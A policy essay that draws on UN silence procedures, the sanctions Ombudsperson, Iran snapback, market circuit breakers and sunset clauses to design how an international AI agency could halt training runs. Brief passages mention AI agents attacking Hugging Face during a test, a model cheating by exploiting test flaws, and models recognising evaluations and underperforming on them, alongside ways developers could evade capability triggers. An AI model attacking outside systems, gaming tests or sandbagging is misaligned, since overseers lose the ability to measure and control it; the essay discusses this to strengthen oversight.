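### The General Assembly without meetings

In March 2020 the General Assembly could no longer bring 193 delegations into one hall. On 27 March it adopted *Decision 74/544* (United Nations, 2020), which let its president circulate drafts under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. He first had to consult the General Committee, a smaller steering group. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a similar procedure a week later, according to IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic* (2020).

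The Assembly normally votes if it cannot reach consensus, and a majority is enough for most resolutions. Under the new procedure, the Assembly could adopt a resolution without meeting, but an objection from any member could defeat the resolution.

The United Nations' *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that passed by silence between March and August. Most were routine. Twenty-one of the resolutions passed on 30 June, and nearly all of those concerned peacekeeping finances, because the peacekeeping budget year starts on 1 July. Many of the decisions postponed meetings. Only two resolutions dealt mainly with the pandemic.

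Other drafts about the pandemic failed. Russia proposed a declaration of solidarity that also criticised sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. On 2 April the Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, extended the deadline by several days. In a second letter that day, Muhammad-Bande (2020) ended the procedure at once, saying that somebody had broken the silence and that more time would not resolve the differences. Russia's revised text failed on 22 April. A Saudi draft welcoming a G20 plan to support the world economy failed the same day because Syria and Iran objected, according to the Associated Press's *UN rejects 2 COVID-19 resolutions from Russia, Saudi Arabia*.

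Governments blocked these texts even though none would have been binding. The United States disliked another resolution, on access to vaccines and medicines, partly because it praised the WHO. But diplomats told AFP that the United States objected just after the deadline on 20 April, so the resolution stood. AFP's *US failed to block UN virus vaccine resolution* reports that the Assembly took an unusually long three hours to announce the result. A powerful government had apparently consented by accident, and if an AI agency imposed a binding halt this way, the government concerned might well refuse to accept it.

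In June, Muhammad-Bande proposed a way for the Assembly to vote without meeting. His draft had to go through the silence procedure, and at least one member objected, according to the United Nations' record of *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020). A single government could therefore preserve the rule that gave it a veto. The Assembly had already agreed on a separate method for elections, but it kept using the silence procedure for other decisions until it could meet again. The drafters of an emergency procedure should decide beforehand how to return to the normal one, because the members who benefit from the emergency rule may be able to keep it.

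Members did not always find it embarrassing to object. The same month, six governments broke the silence on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because it included the phrase "shared vision for a common future", which resembled a slogan of China's president, Xi Jinping. According to The Wire, a British diplomat wrote on behalf of all six in a letter that did not mention China. Governments that object together can share the blame, so a silence procedure puts less pressure on a government that has allies.

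### Written votes in the Security Council

In the Security Council, which has only 15 members, a resolution still needed nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members could veto it. Members had 24 hours to send their votes by letter. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, they could then explain their votes in writing within six hours of receiving the result. Security Council Report's *New Security Council Working Methods in the midst of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the president had to announce the outcome by video within 12 hours of the end of voting. The process could therefore take up to 36 hours. The resolution had the same legal status as one adopted in the chamber.

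The Council adopted four resolutions this way in late March. Three renewed the mandates of existing missions or expert groups, and the fourth concerned the safety of peacekeepers.

Voting in writing did not speed up the negotiations. On 23 March, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic. The Council adopted a resolution supporting one 100 days later, on 1 July. For much of that time, the United States and China disagreed about whether the text should mention the WHO. In July, Russia and China twice used written votes to veto proposals that would have kept two border crossings open for aid to Syria. The existing permission expired on 10 July, and the next day the Council renewed it for only one crossing.

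An AI agency could copy the 24-hour vote, especially if its council members worked in different time zones. The vote only starts once a text is ready, so the agency could save more time by agreeing on a standard halt order in advance. In an emergency, its staff would only have to fill in the site, the evidence and the length of the halt.

The Council's new methods drew complaints about secrecy. Its members could not agree whether to announce their video meetings, broadcast them or keep records. On 30 March, a group of 25 states wrote to the Council's president with its concerns, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020). The Assembly's procedure was more opaque than the Council's, which at least published the votes and the members' explanations. Reporters had to rely on anonymous diplomats to learn who had blocked the first Russian draft, and their lists differ. Associated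 Press's list included Britain but not Georgia, and AFP's did the reverse.

If an AI agency used a silence procedure, it should require objectors to give their names and reasons. A government would probably find it harder to block a halt if it had to explain publicly why its company's run was safe. It might still block the halt, but other governments could then judge its explanation.

### The Emergency Platform

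After the pandemic, Guterres wanted the UN to respond faster to disasters that affect many countries at once. Kosolapova, a policy adviser at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, traces his proposal for an "Emergency Platform" to a 2021 report. Guterres set out the details in March 2023. The United Nations policy brief describes the platform as a set of protocols that the UN could activate when needed. It would not have been a permanent body.

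Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene a platform himself in response to shocks such as large-scale disruption in cyberspace, after consulting the governments and UN bodies concerned. The platform would have released existing resources and divided the work among governments, UN agencies and other organisations, according to the Stimson Center (2024), an American think tank. It could not have ordered anyone to stop an activity.

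The Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, promises to "strengthen the international response to complex global shocks", according to the United Nations' *Chapter V*. But the pact gives the Secretary-General no standing authority to convene an emergency platform. By mid-2025, UN staff had set up an internal task team and written a short paper on existing arrangements, and their next step was to consult member states, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*.

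Governments may have disliked the proposal because it could have applied to almost any kind of disaster. They did give the WHO's Director-General a standing power, but only for health emergencies. A similarly narrow power over AI might be easier to negotiate than a general one.

### Sanctions by silence

The Security Council began its counter-terrorism sanctions in 1999, against the Taliban, and soon extended them to al-Qaida. All UN members must freeze the assets of anyone on the sanctions list and bar them from travelling or buying arms. A committee of all 15 Council members decides who goes on the list. It is still in use, and the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced a new name on 26 March 2026.

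A government proposes a name and sends the committee its reasons. If no member objects before the deadline, the person goes on the list. The committee allowed 48 hours in 2001 and now normally allows ten working days, though the chair can shorten this in urgent cases. A member can also place a "hold" on the proposal to get more time or information. A hold has the same effect as an objection while it lasts. Before the committee introduced time limits, members sometimes kept holds in place for years.

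China used holds and objections for a decade to keep Masood Azhar, who leads a militant group based in Pakistan, off the UN sanctions list. In February 2019, after the group claimed responsibility for a bombing that killed 40 Indian police officers, France, Britain and the United States proposed his name again. On the day of the deadline for objections, China placed a hold. It withdrew the hold under diplomatic pressure, and Azhar was added to the list on 1 May, about nine weeks after the proposal.

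In the early years the committee needed unanimity to remove a name as well as to add one, so once a person was listed, any single member could keep them on the list indefinitely. An AI agency that used a silence procedure both to impose halts and to lift them would have a similar problem. The developer's government could block a halt, but if it missed the deadline or agreed to a short pause, a rival could prevent the run from restarting.

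### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. The European Union froze the assets he held there. He denied supporting terrorism, but he had received neither the evidence nor a chance to reply. Listed people could not yet apply to the committee themselves and had to persuade a government to apply for them.

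Kadi challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. He lost in 2005 because the lower court held that it had almost no power to review measures the Security Council required. The EU's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2008. It ruled that EU measures had to respect fundamental rights even when they carried out UN sanctions, though it claimed no authority over the Security Council itself. The court annulled the freeze because Kadi had been unable to defend himself, but left it in place for up to three months so that EU officials could correct the procedure.

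The European Commission sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the EU's member governments and Britain appealed, but the highest court upheld the result in July 2013. It ruled that officials had to support at least one sufficiently detailed reason with evidence, and that they had not.

The judgments were a serious problem for the Security Council because the 27 countries then in the EU could not fully enforce its sanctions list if European courts kept annulling asset freezes. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. At first, the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, where a single member could still block a removal.

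In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the default. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or the Council decides otherwise. The table compares this rule with the other procedures.

| | Members | Time to respond | What prevents the decision | If nobody responds |
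|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, 2020 | 193 | At least 72 hours | One objection | It passes |
| Security Council written vote, 2020 | 15 | 24 hours | Fewer than nine votes in favour, or one veto | It fails |
| Adding a name to the sanctions list | 15 | Normally ten working days | One objection or hold | The name goes on |
| Removing a name on the Ombudsperson's advice | 15 | 60 days after the committee considers the report | Unanimous opposition, or a decision by the Security Council | The name comes off |

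The change mattered in practice. The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case and nearly 11 years after it had listed him. Of the first 74 requests to complete the process, 57 succeeded and 17 failed, according to a report by the Ombudsperson. Neither the committee nor the Council appears ever to have overturned a recommendation to remove a name.

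The success rate of 77 percent suggests that many people had stayed on the list longer than they should have. It does not mean that 77 percent of the names on the list were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there is a good reason to list somebody now, so a person who has left al-Qaida can succeed even if the original decision was correct.

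Requests have since slowed. The office accepted 111 petitions in its first 14 years and none in the latest reporting period, according to a United Nations (2024) report. But it is still active, and the committee removed another name in June 2025 after receiving an Ombudsperson's report (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

The safeguard has weaknesses. The Ombudsperson serves only this list, so people on most of the UN's other sanctions lists have nothing comparable. The post was vacant for about 11 months in 2017 and 2018, which delayed cases. The Ombudsperson can see secret intelligence only if the government that holds it agrees.

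### When emergency powers become permanent

The sanctions list is also a test of a theory about emergency powers. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines how the Security Council, the WHO and the EU stretched their authority during crises and intruded on the rights of others. Member states sometimes make such powers permanent later, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, and sometimes restrict them, which he calls a rollback.

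*International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, the political scientist's summary of his own theory in E-International Relations, argues that the outcome depends on which side has more rhetorical power. Supporters need to persuade others that the measures were proportionate, meaning that they were necessary and effective and that their drawbacks were not too great. The WHO's response to SARS led to a ratchet, while its response to swine flu led to a backlash and some restrictions on its authority.

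The theory explains much of the list's history. In October 2001 few governments wanted to argue that freezing suspected terrorists' assets was excessive. By 2008 that argument was much easier to make, because Kadi's assets had been frozen for seven years and he still had not seen the evidence. The court's ruling gave the criticism credibility, since nobody could dismiss European judges as al-Qaida sympathizers.

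The list has features of both categories. The Security Council kept the power and still adds names more than 20 years later, but individuals gained a right of review they had not had before. One could call this a rollback of the abuses or a ratchet with safeguards, and a theory that allows both descriptions is hard to prove wrong.

A simpler explanation of the case is that the European courts could make a large part of the sanctions unenforceable. The Security Council might have created the Ombudsperson to protect the sanctions list even if its members had found the judges' reasoning unconvincing. Both the reasoning and the threat to enforcement probably mattered, but it is impossible to tell from one case which mattered more.

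Both explanations suggest that AI companies would get safeguards faster than Kadi did. A leading developer has lawyers, lobbyists and millions of customers, and its home government may take its side. That would make a careless halt hard to sustain, but the company could use the same influence to weaken the power to halt work even if that power had worked properly.

### What a halted company would need

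In the 2008 ruling, the European court accepted that officials need not warn people before freezing their assets, because those people might move the money. Officials must give their reasons when they freeze the assets or as soon as possible afterwards. The same rule is sensible for AI. If an agency announced that it was considering halting a run, somebody at the company could copy the model to another site. Once the run has stopped, the agency has much less reason to delay its explanation.

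The explanation must be specific enough for the company to answer. If the order stated that a run had sent data to an outside server at 21:40 on Friday, engineers could check their logs and show that the connection was authorised or that the clock was wrong. They could do little to answer an order without details, like the American letter on Fable 5.

Some evidence would have to stay secret, for example if it came from a spy inside the company. The reviewer should still be able to see it and give the company as full a summary as possible. An AI treaty should require governments to show the reviewer such evidence, because a government that had pushed for the halt might otherwise withhold weak evidence.

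The company should be able to apply directly, because its own government might have asked for the halt or might not want to spend diplomatic effort on a small firm. The treaty should also name a deputy reviewer, since a vacancy of even a week could leave a company with nobody to hear its case.

The review would have to be far quicker than the UN's. The Ombudsperson normally has four months to gather information and another two for discussions and a report before the committee considers the case. An AI reviewer might have three days to report. If she recommended lifting the halt, it could end 24 hours later unless a majority of the council voted to keep it. In a council of 15, eight governments could overrule her. In MIRI's two-country council, a majority would require both the United States and China, so neither alone could keep a rival's project shut against the reviewer's advice.

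This default is riskier for AI than for sanctions. Governments can try to freeze a person's assets again if the Ombudsperson is wrong about them, but a second order may come too late if the reviewer is wrong about a model that can break out of its test environment. The agency could reduce the risk by letting the company restart in stages, beginning with a run that has inspectors on site and no outside connections. The company could then continue most of its work while the council considered whether to lift the remaining restrictions.

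## Restrictions that start without a vote: the Iran snapback and market circuit breakers

When the UN Ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the sanctions list, the name comes off unless governments agree to keep it. In 2015 the Security Council set the opposite default for Iran, under which old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Stock exchanges use a simpler automatic trigger, halting trading once prices fall by a set percentage. An AI agency could copy either the Iran rule or the exchanges' trigger if it expected its council to be slow or divided.

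### How one letter could bring back sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. If Iran cheated, the Security Council would normally have needed a new resolution to punish it, and Russia or China could have vetoed one. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously that month, removed this obstacle through a procedure known as snapback. The full text appears in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure has four steps:

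1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council must vote within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the resolution does not pass, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

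The Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto would end it. France could send the notice, veto the draft resolution and restore the sanctions even if the other 14 members wanted to keep them lifted. Germany could start the 30-day period without a seat on the Council, but the sanctions would then return only if a permanent member vetoed the draft or too few members voted for it.

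The state giving notice needed only to believe that a serious breach had occurred. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but those views could not stop the countdown. The notifying state could stop it by telling the Council that the problem was solved.

The same resolution contained a second reverse vote, which favoured permission. If a commission of the deal's participants recommended approving a nuclear-related sale to Iran, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected the recommendation within five working days. A single permanent member could therefore protect a sale by vetoing the rejection.

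### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Two years later, his government wanted to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that would otherwise expire in October 2020. The Security Council voted on the extension on 14 August, with two members in favour, two against and 11 abstaining, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020). Six days later, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, delivered a snapback notice.

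The United States argued that resolution 2231 still listed it by name as a participant in the deal. Britain, France and Germany replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to its president to reject the notice, and on 25 August he said he was "not in the position to take further action".

If the notice was valid, the sanctions would return unless the Council acted, so this refusal should have helped the United States. Washington declared the sanctions restored on 19 September. But *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions* (Davenport, 2020) reports that Guterres told the Council he would not act on the declaration because of "uncertainty" about the sanctions' status. The three European governments wrote that the American notice was "incapable of having any legal effect". The United States threatened to use its own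 sanctions against anyone who broke the UN arms embargo, but it could not make the UN treat its notice as valid.

Because of the reverse vote, governments argued about whether the letter invoking snapback was valid rather than whether Iran deserved sanctions, and resolution 2231 didn't say who should decide. An AI treaty with a similar procedure would need a current list of the states that may use it, and someone who could rule within a day or two on whether a notice was valid.

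### The European snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the snapback power was due to expire. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) says they argued that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, and that inspectors could not account for several hundred kilograms of its most highly enriched material. The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

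South Korea, as the Council's president, proposed the required resolution on 8 September, and the Council voted on it on 19 September (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*). Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months and lost by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York.

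Since the first draft had only four of the nine votes it needed, the sanctions would have returned even if no one had used a veto. The reverse vote still mattered because Russia and China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution, even though the nine opponents would have been just enough to pass one.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave notice | The United States, on 20 August | Britain, France and Germany, on 28 August |
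| Vote on keeping the sanctions lifted | None | 4 in favour, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| Claimed return of the sanctions | 19 September | 27 September |
| Who rejected the notice | 13 of the 15 Council members | China and Russia on the Council, and Iran |
| What UN staff did | Nothing | Restored the committee's website and its sanctions list |

The last row comes partly from *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback* (DiCarlo, 2025), in which the head of the UN's political department told the Council that the sanctions had applied again since 27 September. In both years, UN staff had to decide whether the conditions were met, so even this trigger depended on their judgement. In 2025 they had a notice from three governments that were still in the deal, a completed vote and nine Council members who supported the result.

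Governments were also slow to use the power. DiCarlo cited inspectors' findings that Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021, but the European governments did not give notice until four and a half years later. Snapback restored all the old sanctions at once, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would stop keeping its side of the deal if that happened. The Europeans may have hesitated because they had no milder version to use first.

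### Valid sanctions without a working committee

China, Iran and Russia never accepted the outcome. Their joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argued that the Europeans had no right to give notice because they had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. It also declared that resolution 2231 had expired. Britain had already answered, before the September vote, that the resolution required only a notice from a participant.

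The sanctions had returned by default, but the committee that oversees them decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) notes that the committee held no meetings in about nine months. UN officials proposed eight people for the panel of experts that would have investigated breaches, but the committee did not approve them, apparently because China and Russia objected. In June 2026 Colombia circulated a report on the committee's work under a silence procedure, and the same two governments blocked it.

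In March, Russia forced a vote on whether the Council should discuss the sanctions and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. In September the Council split the same way over extending the experts' mandate, but the veto did apply to that vote and the proposal failed, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, MacIntosh, Britain's ambassador, conceded that the experts would no longer operate but insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member.

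The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the American ambassador accused Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, and announced plans for a monitoring panel outside the Council. The accusation is hard to check without the experts who would have investigated it. The sanctions seem to bind mainly the governments that wanted them. Their effect on the nuclear programme cannot be isolated, because Iran had shut inspectors out of its nuclear sites in June 2025 and the United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign in February 2026. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the inspectors were still waiting for access in September.

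An AI agency could face the same problem. If the United States used a reverse vote to halt a training run in China, the order might be legally valid while the chips kept running. The agency could at least avoid losing its monitors if its treaty made the right to inspect the site, the inspectors' appointments and their funding take effect with the halt, without a later vote.

Resolution 2231 was also easier for the major powers to accept because its target was Iran, and it states that the deal sets no precedent for any other state. An AI treaty would also target the strongest states. Under a reverse vote in MIRI's two-country council, Washington could halt a Chinese run by refusing to approve its continuation, and Beijing could respond by halting an American one. Some people would welcome that, but the two governments probably would not sign such a treaty unless it limited how often each could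 use the power.

The 30-day countdown would also have to be far shorter. Iran kept its sanctions relief until the last evening, which gave diplomats time to negotiate, but many training runs would finish within 30 days.

### Trading halts in New York and Shanghai

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when a stock index falls too far below the previous day's close. The pause gives traders time to check the news and find out who still wants to buy. The SEC, the US market regulator, approved thresholds based on the S&P 500 index of large companies. China introduced its own version at the start of 2016, using an index of 300 large companies.

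| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7 percent: 15 minutes | 5 percent: 15 minutes |
| Second threshold | 13 percent: 15 minutes | 7 percent: rest of the day |
| Third threshold | 20 percent: rest of the day | None |
| Late in the day | No halt for the first two thresholds from 3:25 p.m. | A halt at 5 percent lasts until the close |

A 7 percent fall halts trading whether it reflects panic or a sensible reaction to bad news, so nobody has to judge which it is. A needless halt is tolerable because it lasts only 15 minutes.

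In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, but the fall did not reach the 10 percent then needed to trigger the first halt in trading. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes a consensus that a halt would have been better, and the American thresholds were later lowered.

As the pandemic spread in 2020, the market fell past the 7 percent threshold and trading halted on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. These were the first market-wide halts since 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. In September the SEC asked the exchanges to study the halts, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) followed six months later. An AI agency should review its automatic halts too, because a threshold set before it has been used is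 partly a guess.

China's stock market circuit breaker was triggered on its first day, 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 percent. Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market hit both limits again, reaching the second about two minutes after trading resumed, and the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

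### Whether traders rush towards a threshold

The Chinese failure fits a theory that economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling then causes the halt. After the first halt in Shanghai, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker made prices much more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. They found support for the model's predictions in market data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices became six times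 as strong when the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. Because these shares were rising, buyers as well as sellers seem to have hurried to trade, although the sample was small.

The American evidence from March 2020 is less favourable to the theory. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to avoid trading aggressively just before the halts, and that prices steadied afterwards. The WFE represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in this result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market, although volatility rose immediately after trading resumed.

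The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold in March 2020, but it also quoted a report in which the New York exchange said the market then settled near the 7 percent line on three of the four days. The faster fall is weak evidence for a magnet effect because researchers see the approach to a halt only on days when prices fell far enough to trigger one, and prices might have fallen just as quickly on those days without a breaker.

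The magnet effect probably occurs in some conditions, and China's rules created nearly ideal ones. The thresholds were close together and the second halt was long. In addition, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* points out that most traders were individuals. The American thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart, and the first two halts are short, so traders have less reason to panic.

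Whether AI developers would rush depends on whose work the halt covers. Traders rush to sell because other people's sales can close the market to them. If each training run had its own limit, one company's run couldn't halt another's, and a developer would have more reason to stay below the limit than to rush to reach it. But both treaty drafts would let the agency pause a whole class of runs because of one alarming result. If news of such a result leaked, competitors might skip safety tests to finish their own runs before the pause, or copy their models to a country outside the treaty.

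### A computing limit as a trigger

A limit on training computation is the simplest numerical trigger for AI because a developer can estimate in advance whether a run will cross it. For most language models, the computation is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁴ limit in the two treaty drafts. With 2.4 trillion tokens it takes just over 10²⁴ and becomes illegal. An inspector could check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

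Those extra 400 billion tokens would probably make little difference to how dangerous the model was. The content of the training data matters more. A model trained on software flaws is a greater risk to other people's servers than one trained on weather records, even if both took the same amount of computation to train.

Training computation also doesn't account for what happens after training. A developer can give a finished model more time on each problem, better tools, or hundreds of copies of itself to work with. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so no limit on training computation, however low, would have been crossed at that moment. Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit, so both drafts let the director-general lower it.

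### Three scores for one model

A capability trigger would address this by measuring what a model can do. One candidate is the "time horizon" used by METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

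chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *β* is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon. A horizon of 20 hours therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the model may finish in minutes.

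In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR used different scoring for attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. The estimate is lower if these attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. Tests contain few tasks that take a person several days, so a handful of attempts can move the upper end of the curve far.

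Suppose a treaty required a halt at 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on one estimate and well above it on the other two, so OpenAI and a rival government could each cite METR to support its position. The lowest estimate might also be the least reassuring, because if cheating counts as failure, a model that breaks the rules more often gets a lower score. That makes it less likely to trigger a halt, even though rule-breaking may be the best reason to stop it.

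### How a developer could stay under the line

Companies can aim to stay just below a fixed threshold. French firms take on extra legal duties at 50 employees, and unusually many have 49. AI developers would have more ways to do this, some of them lawful.

| What the developer does | Which trigger it avoids | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a run just below the limit and resumes training later | Computing limit | Add up all training of a model and its later versions |
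| Trains a small model on a larger model's answers | Computing limit | Count part of the larger model's training as well |
| Trains less and gives the finished model more time per task | Computing limit | Test the model with as much time as customers can buy |
| Tests the model with poor tools or a short time allowance | Capability score | Choose the tools and the allowance itself |
| Submits an early version for testing | Capability score | Test the latest saved copy on dates it does not announce |
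| Trains the model to do badly on familiar kinds of test | Capability score | Keep its tasks secret and retrain a copy to look for hidden skills |

The last of these has a precedent in the car industry. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model may also recognise a test, and it could perform badly without its developer intending it.

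These remedies also have problems. Many developers train on text that other companies' models generated, so counting the larger model's computation could push almost every new model over the limit. Secret tasks are harder to game, but a company that fails can't easily challenge the result, so an independent reviewer would have to see the tasks.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests another remedy, halting a market when volatility reaches a set level. Its model predicts fewer side effects from this than from halting at a fixed price. The nearest AI equivalent would be a trigger based on sudden change, such as a score that doubles between two saved copies of a model. This might catch an unexpected jump well below the official limit. A developer could avoid setting off the trigger by saving and testing copies more often, unless the agency fixed the intervals.

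### A halt or only a meeting

A threshold can trigger closer supervision without stopping the work, as it does under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Any restriction needs a separate decision.

This suits a measurement that is only loosely related to danger. If a disputed score stopped a run automatically, the agency would halt many harmless projects and companies would fight over every test. If the score only made the council meet, an error would waste an evening of its members' time. But the council might meet and do nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June and advised against stopping the test, and a council of diplomats could just as easily accept a company's reassurance.

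An immediate halt is easier to defend when the trigger is a clear event, the danger could spread within hours and the pause is short. An AI system connecting to an outside server without permission could meet all three conditions, and so could a company cutting off the agency's monitoring equipment. In the second case, a halt would also keep a developer with something to hide from gaining by the cutoff. Staff could check either event in the logs, and a false alarm would delay a training run by only a few hours.

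For capability scores, the agency could combine a meeting with a reverse vote. If a model crossed the threshold at noon on Monday, the council would have until noon on Wednesday to meet and examine the evidence. The run would then pause unless eight of the 15 members had voted to let it continue, so governments could not keep it going by staying away. Two days would be too long if the model were already attacking other computers, so such an attack needs a separate trigger that pauses the run immediately.

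The treaty would also have to specify who certifies that a model has crossed the line, and how. The UN's staff had to make a similar judgement about Iran in 2020 and 2025, with little guidance from the snapback text. If an AI treaty set the line at 40 hours but did not explain how to score cheating, the official who chose between 11.3 and 71 hours would in effect decide alone whether the procedure started.

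## Sunset clauses and rising majorities for renewing emergency measures

A halt that begins with an automatic trigger also needs a way to end. There is more precedent for this in national constitutions than in international agencies, because governments that take emergency powers often want to keep them. A sunset clause sets a fixed end date, a confirmation vote can end a measure sooner, and a rising majority rule allows any number of renewals but requires a larger majority each time.

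### Fixed dates and confirmation votes

The Roman Republic had one of the strictest time limits. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) recounts that a Roman dictator could serve for at most six months. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none overstayed. Modern Poland is almost as strict. Its president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house of parliament can extend it once, by 60 days.

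Ackerman thinks Poland's 150-day limit on states of emergency is a mistake because emergency powers end even if the danger continues, which tempts the government to break the law. An AI agency with the same limit would have to let a dangerous training run restart on day 151 or violate its own treaty.

Under the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996), a president's declaration of war, called a state of national defence, lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days. But the president also has seven days to summon Parliament if it isn't sitting, so waiting until the last day would leave Parliament only hours to debate. An AI treaty should set an earlier deadline for the council to meet than for it to vote.

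A single confirmation vote does little to stop an emergency measure from lasting too long. Many constitutions therefore require regular renewals, but a simple majority can usually keep renewing a measure indefinitely. In Israel, a state of emergency expires within a year unless renewed, yet when Ackerman wrote, the country had been under one since its creation. The time limits at the WHO (three months) and the Seabed Authority (90 days) offer even less protection if the official who issued the measure can renew it.

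### Ackerman's rising scale

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and expected more like them. His proposal would let the government detain suspects on weaker evidence than usual, but make this power steadily harder to keep. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for at most two weeks if it was not. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

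He gives several reasons for the rising scale:

- Each vote forces a public debate on whether the emergency is still necessary.
- Detention does more damage the longer it lasts, because people lose their jobs and their ties to family and friends.
- A governing party can use an emergency to win elections. The scale gives the opposition a growing power to stop this.
- A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers gently.
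- Legislators can support the emergency at first, when opposing it would look weak, and vote against it later.

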